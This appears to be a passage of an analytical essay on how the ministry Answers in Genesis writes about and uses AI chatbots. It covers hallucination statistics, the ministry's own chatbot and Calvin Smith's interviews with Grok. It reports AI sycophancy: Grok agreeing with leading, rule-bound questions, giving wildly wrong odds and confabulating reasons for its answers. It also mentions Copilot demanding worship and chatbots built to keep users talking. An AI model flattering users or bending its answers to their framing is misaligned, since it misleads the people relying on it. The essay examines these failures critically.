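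Only the February episode has AI in its title, "AI 'Resurrecting' the Dead? Christians, Beware!" Its description quotes Genesis 1:27, on the image of God, but the verse may not be there because of AI, since the descriptions of two January episodes about transgender athletes quote it too. The descriptions list the stories but not the hosts' opinions of them. It is easier to work out what the ministry's printed articles imply about each case.

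To make a digital copy of a dead man, a company gives a language model his messages, and the model writes new ones in the same style. If Engler is right that souls last forever, the man still exists somewhere else and the program isn't him, even if it turned out to be conscious. A nonbeliever can reach the same conclusion without the soul, because the company could have made the copy while the man was alive, and then there would plainly have been two of them. Deuteronomy 18 forbids consulting the dead, but that law wouldn't literally apply, because on the ministry's own view the user isn't talking to a dead person. A strict reader of the Bible would have to object instead that the product deceives people or keeps them from grieving.

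Engler's rule that a chatbot can't be a pastor applies to the AI Jesus. According to the headline on the program's list, the hologram takes confession, but the Lucerne chapel that installed it described it as an experiment in conversation, not a confessional. Evangelicals don't confess to priests anyway, and they would presumably object to a machine that speaks as Jesus whether or not it had a mind.

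The same goes for marriage. Answers in Genesis holds that marriage joins a man and a woman, which rules out marrying software whether or not it can love. The denial that software can love is more useful to a teenager who doesn't share that belief about marriage and thinks a chatbot loves her back. The survey is poor evidence that many such teenagers exist, because it came from Joi AI, a company that sells AI companions and benefits if marrying one sounds normal.

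The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide, sued Character.AI over a chatbot to which her son had become intensely attached. Whether the chatbot had a mind makes no difference to how much harm it could do, but it does affect who is to blame. Sanders compares AI to a knife, which isn't responsible for whether it cuts peppers or people, and says that a chatbot likewise isn't at fault for its user's commands. This comparison leaves out the maker. Knives don't start conversations, whereas Sanders himself had warned a few months earlier that chatbots are "just designed to keep you talking to them." If that's true, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed them, and a lawsuit against the maker makes sense on his own premises.

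The ministry's denial is most useful against the delusions. One man in the Futurism article on the program's June list called ChatGPT "Mama" and announced that he was the messiah of a new AI religion. Someone near him needed to tell him, early and bluntly, that ChatGPT was not a god. Engler's article is blunt about this, but that might not have been enough. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned a user's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

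## The ministry's chatbot and its interviews with Grok: AI as a source of truth

Answers in Genesis warns readers not to treat chatbots as a source of truth. It has also advertised its own chatbot, and in 2025 the head of its Canadian branch published a series of interviews in which Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, agreed that God made the world.

The simplest reason for the warning is that chatbots make mistakes. Sanders tells young readers that AI has given him links to journal articles that don't exist. He writes that AI hallucinates "sometimes nearly 50% of the time." In his last paragraph he drops the "sometimes" and writes that AI "has a nearly 50% error rate."

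### Where the 50 percent comes from

Sanders's footnote cites Live Science's *AI hallucinates more frequently as it gets more advanced*, a June 2025 news story about tests that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran on its own models. The o3 model hallucinated 33 percent of the time, and the smaller o4-mini 48 percent. The older o1 hallucinated less than half as often as either. The test, PersonQA, consists of questions about public figures, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025). OpenAI uses it to provoke hallucinations, and small models do badly on it because they store fewer facts. So "nearly 50%" is the result for the worst of three models on one difficult test, and doesn't measure how often ChatGPT will be wrong when a child asks about photosynthesis.

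The figure was also becoming outdated when Sanders used it. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before his article came out, and the company's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less. The paper attributes hallucination to training and testing that reward guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will sometimes score a point, while one that answers "I don't know" never will. On another hard quiz, o4-mini almost never declined to answer and got 75 percent of the questions wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined about half of them and got 26 percent wrong, although it answered no more of them correctly.

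No single current figure replaces Sanders's, because the error rate depends heavily on the model and the questions. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus asks new models for facts about himself and counts the false claims. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, made two. GPT-5.2, a month later, and Claude Opus 4.5, in February 2026, made none. The test is tiny, and some much older models also passed it, but these results are hard to reconcile with a general error rate of one in two.

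Sanders's second complaint is that chatbots learn from the internet, where most science websites say that the earth is old and that humans evolved. If he asked AI about either, it "would almost certainly give me the wrong answer." A chatbot that puts the earth's age at about 4.5 billion years is accurately reporting what geologists have concluded, and its answer is wrong only if Scripture outranks their evidence, as the ministry holds. Better training would therefore not change this answer, though it would reduce hallucinations.

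### AI as an idol

Engler worries more about people's trust in AI than about its errors. In her March 2025 article, she argues that language models pull together information so quickly that they can seem all-knowing, and that people may come to treat them as the final authority on truth. She points out that these systems inherit bias and sometimes invent things because fallible people build them and train them on the writing of other fallible people. She also expects people to lose reasoning and research skills if they hand that work to machines. Sanders tells children more bluntly that using AI "makes you dumber."

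Some of her examples involve actual worship. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded Way of the Future, a religious movement around AI, and some occult practitioners use chatbots to write esoteric texts. She considers idolatry more dangerous than machines that could overpower humanity, because it destroys souls. That ranking makes sense if she is right about eternity. But few people worship AI, and she makes a better point about the more ordinary problem of people who stop checking what it tells them.

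Engler also explains that Microsoft's Copilot once demanded worship from users because they had prompted it to act out delusions of grandeur. So by March 2025, the ministry's own writer on AI had described how a user can steer a chatbot into making an extraordinary claim.

### The ministry's own chatbot

Answers in Genesis promotes a chatbot below one of its videos with Engler: "Check out our new AI chatbot on our website." The ministry does not say there which material the chatbot draws on or how far users should trust it, and it is unclear whether the ministry still offers it.

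The biologist Joel Duff, a Christian critic of young-earth creationism, had predicted such a tool in June 2024, in The Natural Historian's *Answers from Genesis*. He reasoned that creationists dislike the answers they get from ChatGPT and its rivals, because those chatbots give the mainstream scientific view and sometimes add that creationism is a fringe view. Answers in Genesis already had a huge stock of articles and videos, so it could build a chatbot that answered from those alone. Duff feared that this would help the ministry maintain "a closed loop of information."

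A group that wants a chatbot to keep to its views usually connects an existing language model to a library of documents. Training a model from scratch would take far more text than any ministry has written. When a user asks a question, the program searches the library for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Brasch reports in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* that Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot, has a library of 27,000 church documents. If the ministry's chatbot works this way, it probably tells users that the earth is about 6,000 years old. But a model trained on the internet, which Sanders distrusts, would still write the answers, and it could misreport the articles it was given.

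In *Should we use AI and LLMs for Christian Apologetics?*, Plant criticizes another group's chatbot and argues that no disclaimer would fix it, since he knows the limits of these systems well and they have still fooled him. He would accept a program that used a language model to find relevant articles and showed only the links. That design would suit Answers in Genesis, because readers would get the ministry's own words and could see who wrote them.

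Duff's worry about a closed loop is reasonable, but a chatbot would add less to the loop than he suggests. Anyone who searches the ministry's website already gets only the ministry's answers, and knows whose they are. The loop matters most for children whose textbooks, videos and news all come from one organization, and Duff lists homeschool curricula among the ministry's products. Such a child may never see the other side's best argument, and a chatbot that answers every follow-up question gives her one less reason to look for it. Duff doesn't object to the technology itself, and he built a custom chatbot to search the ministry's publications, which he says saves him time.

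### "A Talk With Grok"

Calvin Smith's series began in July 2025 with an episode titled "I Convinced Grok God Is Real (Using Math, Science, and Logic)." Later episodes covered Noah's flood and whether humans lived alongside dinosaurs.

He begins by setting rules. In the geology episode, which Coconote's *Geology Principles and Fossilization* transcribes, he asks Grok to treat him as a new user and give short answers, yes or no where possible. It must use only "strict logic, mathematical probability, and observational science." It must not presuppose God or materialism, or appeal to "consensus science," which can be wrong.

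Christian Daily International's *Apologist’s Grok 4 AI 'origin of life' experiment highlights contrast* describes the first episode. Smith asked how likely it was that the simplest possible living thing, with 200 to 300 genes, had assembled itself by unguided chemistry. He then asked how likely it was that random mutations would produce one new working gene of about 1,000 DNA letters. Grok gave odds and a comparison for each.

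| | Grok's odds | Grok's comparison | Real odds of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First genome, 200–300 genes | Less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | Picking one specific atom in the observable universe | About 1 in 10⁸⁰ |
| One new gene, 1,000 letters | About 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ | Picking one specific grain of sand from all beaches | About 1 in 10¹⁹ |

The comparisons are wrong by more than a hundred zeros in the first row and nearly six hundred in the second. Grok also gave a genome far better odds of assembling at random than a single gene, which can't be right because a genome contains hundreds of genes. The words "less than" keep the first figure technically true, but it's hard to believe that any calculation produced it.

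The second figure does have a source. DNA has four letters, so 1,000 of them can form 4¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, or about 10⁶⁰². Grok's odds are therefore roughly the chance of getting one particular sequence by picking every letter at random. Biologists don't think genes arise that way. A cell may accidentally duplicate an existing gene. The spare copy then mutates, and natural selection keeps the versions that work. Many different sequences can also do the same job.

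Smith's argument about the origin of life is stronger. He correctly points out that natural selection can't operate until something is copying itself, and nobody has yet shown how that copying began. But researchers look for a first copier much simpler than a cell with 200 genes, so even correct odds for such a cell wouldn't apply to it. A careful answer would have been that nobody knows, but Grok called chemical evolution "effectively impossible."

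Smith then moved to theology. Grok agreed that life implies a designer with a mind, and that the traditional God of the West fits the description. It also endorsed Genesis 1:1 and Psalm 14:1, in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God.

The geology episode proceeds in small steps, and Grok assents to each of them:

1. Modern geology relies on slow processes and has to keep rapid events to a minimum.
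2. A dead organism fossilizes only if something buries it quickly.
3. So every fossil records a rapid event, and the world's rocks contain trillions of fossils.
4. So catastrophes such as floods formed the rock layers, and slow geology has "no validity."

The first step is false, because geologists today attribute many layers to floods, landslides and eruptions. The last step doesn't follow from the others, because a river can bury a tree in an afternoon and then deposit nothing more there for centuries. Smith's main example, the fossil cliffs at Joggins in Nova Scotia, is evidence against him. Upright trees stand there at dozens of separate levels, many still rooted in the soil they grew in, so one forest after another must have had time to grow.

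At the end, Smith asks Grok to answer as it would for a stranger. Grok now attributes the rock layers to slow processes over billions of years, citing "sediment rates and radioactive dating." Both rest on measurements and arithmetic, so Smith's rules should have allowed them from the start. He also asks whether anyone has watched rock form slowly, and Grok says no. But nobody has watched Noah's flood either, and a rule that admits only what people can observe would exclude the creation of the world as well as the slow formation of rock.

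### Why Grok agreed

A chatbot composes each answer as a continuation of the whole conversation, including the user's rules and its own earlier replies. Once it has agreed that every fossil needs a catastrophe, it is most likely to keep agreeing. The demand for short answers makes this worse, because a yes or no leaves no room for a qualification such as "yes, but one burial doesn't date the whole cliff." Many of Smith's questions also contain the answer he wants and end with "Correct?"

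Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. *SycEval*, a study published that year by Aaron Fanous and colleagues at Stanford, tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by disputing their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The objections led to a wrong answer in about 15 percent of cases and to a right one in about 44 percent, so changing an answer when a user objects isn't always a fault. Those models are now old and Grok wasn't among them, but Smith's own experiment suggests a similar tendency in Grok, whose answer reversed when he dropped his rules.

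Small changes in wording can greatly change what Grok says. In the same month as Smith's first episode, Grok's maker, xAI, had to explain why the chatbot had been posting antisemitic remarks. Willison noted that the company partly blamed a line in Grok's standing instructions about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct."

Smith asked Grok why its two answers differed. It replied that its programming favors consensus for ordinary users, while his rules had forced "a deeper analysis." Claussen quotes this reply as if it settled the matter. But a chatbot asked about its own programming usually produces a plausible explanation without inspecting anything, and Smith's question had already suggested this one. Grok also doesn't reliably follow the consensus by default. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes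 an earlier version that promoted fringe views on climate when someone simply asked whether climate change was an urgent threat.

Smith asked Grok what it would tell a new user if consensus science had concluded that 2 + 2 equals 5, and Grok said it would probably answer 5. Smith treats this as an admission of bias toward the consensus, but Grok could just as well have been going along with him.

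Smith stresses that viewers can put the same questions to Grok themselves, and Claussen writes that online commenters have done so and got the same answers. This shows only that the script works reliably. A better test would keep Smith's rules but reverse the slant of the questions, for instance by starting with the measured decay rates of uranium and asking whether they point to an old earth.

### Can the ministry have it both ways?

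Smith tells viewers, "I report you decide," and doesn't claim that Grok is an authority. Christian Daily International says the exercise demonstrates how programming and framing affect a chatbot's answers. On that reading, Smith's position is consistent with Sanders and Engler's, and his video shows why nobody should trust a chatbot on the origin of life.

But that lesson applies to both of Grok's answers. If framing explains why strangers get the answer that the earth is old, it can also explain why Smith got the answer that the flood model is better. Smith treats only the first answer as a product of bias. He calls his parameters reasonable and says the exchange lets people see why creationist beliefs are "very logical." Claussen goes further with a headline in which AI "admits" that evolution is effectively impossible. In the first episode, which had more than half a million views by mid-August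 2025, Smith also put it to Grok that it was "admitting" that evolution is mathematically impossible, as quoted by Christian Daily International. His wording is odd because other writers at his ministry deny that chatbots know what they are saying.

Grok's concessions to Smith are weak evidence because the chatbot tends to agree with its users. A defender might compare Smith to a lawyer questioning a hostile witness, arguing that the concessions should count for more because Grok normally sides with evolution, and that they might impress a viewer who trusts AI too much. But courts allow leading questions to hostile witnesses because they expect those witnesses to resist, and Grok's tendency to agree makes the comparison a poor one. Dennis Petri makes a similar complaint about chatbots of every political slant in *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (Christian Daily International,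 July 2026). He argues that they affirm what their users already believe, when people need instruments that help them find out where they are wrong.

The ministry's most likely defense is that AI is a tool, and that Christians may use it if they check what it produces against Scripture. Sanders says nearly the same thing, and Ken Ham, in the essay that Prata reposted, grants that there are "many good uses for AI." This defense works well enough for the website chatbot, which only helps readers find articles they can then check. It also covers asking Grok for the strongest case on either side, if someone then examines that case.

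A check against Scripture catches only answers that contradict Scripture, so it doesn't cover citing Grok's agreement as support. Grok's odds of one in 10²⁰⁰ pass the check because they favor a creator. Sanders also tells his readers to verify anything AI tells them against a source that isn't AI. A viewer could have applied that rule to the first episode, starting with the number of atoms in the universe.
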